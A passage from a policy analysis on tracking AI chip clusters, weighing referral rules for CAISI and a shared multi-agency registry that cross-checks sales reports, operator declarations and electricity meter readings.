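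The design would fail if CAISI delayed a referral to protect its access. For example, a developer could declare only the Ohio cluster, then four months later finish a model whose training would have kept 16,384 H100s busy for a year. It probably used about three times that many chips. The developer says it rented the rest but takes weeks to name the supplier. It is also about to give CAISI its next model for testing, so CAISI decides to wait. By the time BIS learns of the problem, the missing chips may be in another country. BIS would still have to gather its own evidence, because an estimate based on training time does not prove who owned the chips.

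It would help if Congress required CAISI to refer any discrepancy above a certain size that a company had not explained within 30 days, the same limit that civilian holders of nuclear material have for resolving one. CAISI could then truthfully tell the company that it had to make the referral. But the rule would work only for discrepancies that CAISI recorded, and a tester who wanted to stay on good terms with a company could avoid doing the calculation that would reveal one.

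This design might suit Britain better if ministers kept UK AISI and the export licensing office in separate departments. The institute would still need a law giving it powers over chip owners, and its current staff would need help with inspections.

### One database with separate access rights

Several agencies could also share a database, as two do for American nuclear material. Each would enter the records it already collects and see only what it needs:

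- BIS would enter exports and sellers' reports, and could read chip records and the basic details of clusters.
- Operators would enter their own cluster records and confirm them every year.
- Energy regulators would add the power demand and opening dates of large sites.
- CAISI could read each cluster's capacity and purpose, but not its customers' names.
- EIA could compare the registry with its confidential survey and publish the gap, without entering any survey answers.

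An investigator who wanted a company's full file would have to give a reason, and the system would log the request. An outside auditor could then check whether officials had read files without a valid reason.

The advantage is that an owner hiding chips would have to falsify several records at once. For the Ohio cluster, Nvidia's sales report, the operator's declaration and the local electricity company's meter readings should all imply roughly the same number of chips. If the operator left out half of them, its declaration would match neither the sales report nor the meter readings. The site is below 50 megawatts, so PJM's register would not include its power figure, and the law would have to require the electricity company to report it directly.

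The best argument against sharing is that each agency could assume another was checking the records. The nuclear database had two experienced agencies behind it, and some of its entries still went unconfirmed for decades. Congress could deal with this by naming one agency to hold the registry and take responsibility for the accuracy of the whole database. Congress would then have to choose among the candidates after all, but the choice would matter less if the other agencies could see enough to challenge the holder's figures.

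Mismatched names could cause a more ordinary failure. Nvidia might sell the 16,384 chips to a leasing company in Delaware, whose customer installs them in Ohio, in a building where the electricity account is in the landlord's name. The database would then contain a buyer, an operator and a landlord with no name in common. Software would flag all three entries as incomplete, along with thousands like them, and the staff would eventually stop reading the flags. They could then miss a cluster that somebody had deliberately hidden, because its entries would look much the same.

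A shared site number would prevent most of this. The registry holder could issue one for each building and require it on the owner's confirmation, the operator's cluster record and the electricity account. Sellers could add it if they knew where the chips were going. The number would not reveal that an owner had given a false address, but inspectors would have fewer false alarms to check.

A shared database would also be an attractive target for spies. Access rights limit what an ordinary official can see, but a hacker with an administrator's password could see everything. The agencies could reduce the danger by keeping their records on separate systems and comparing them by site number. Comparisons would then take longer, and each agency would have to keep its own records in order.
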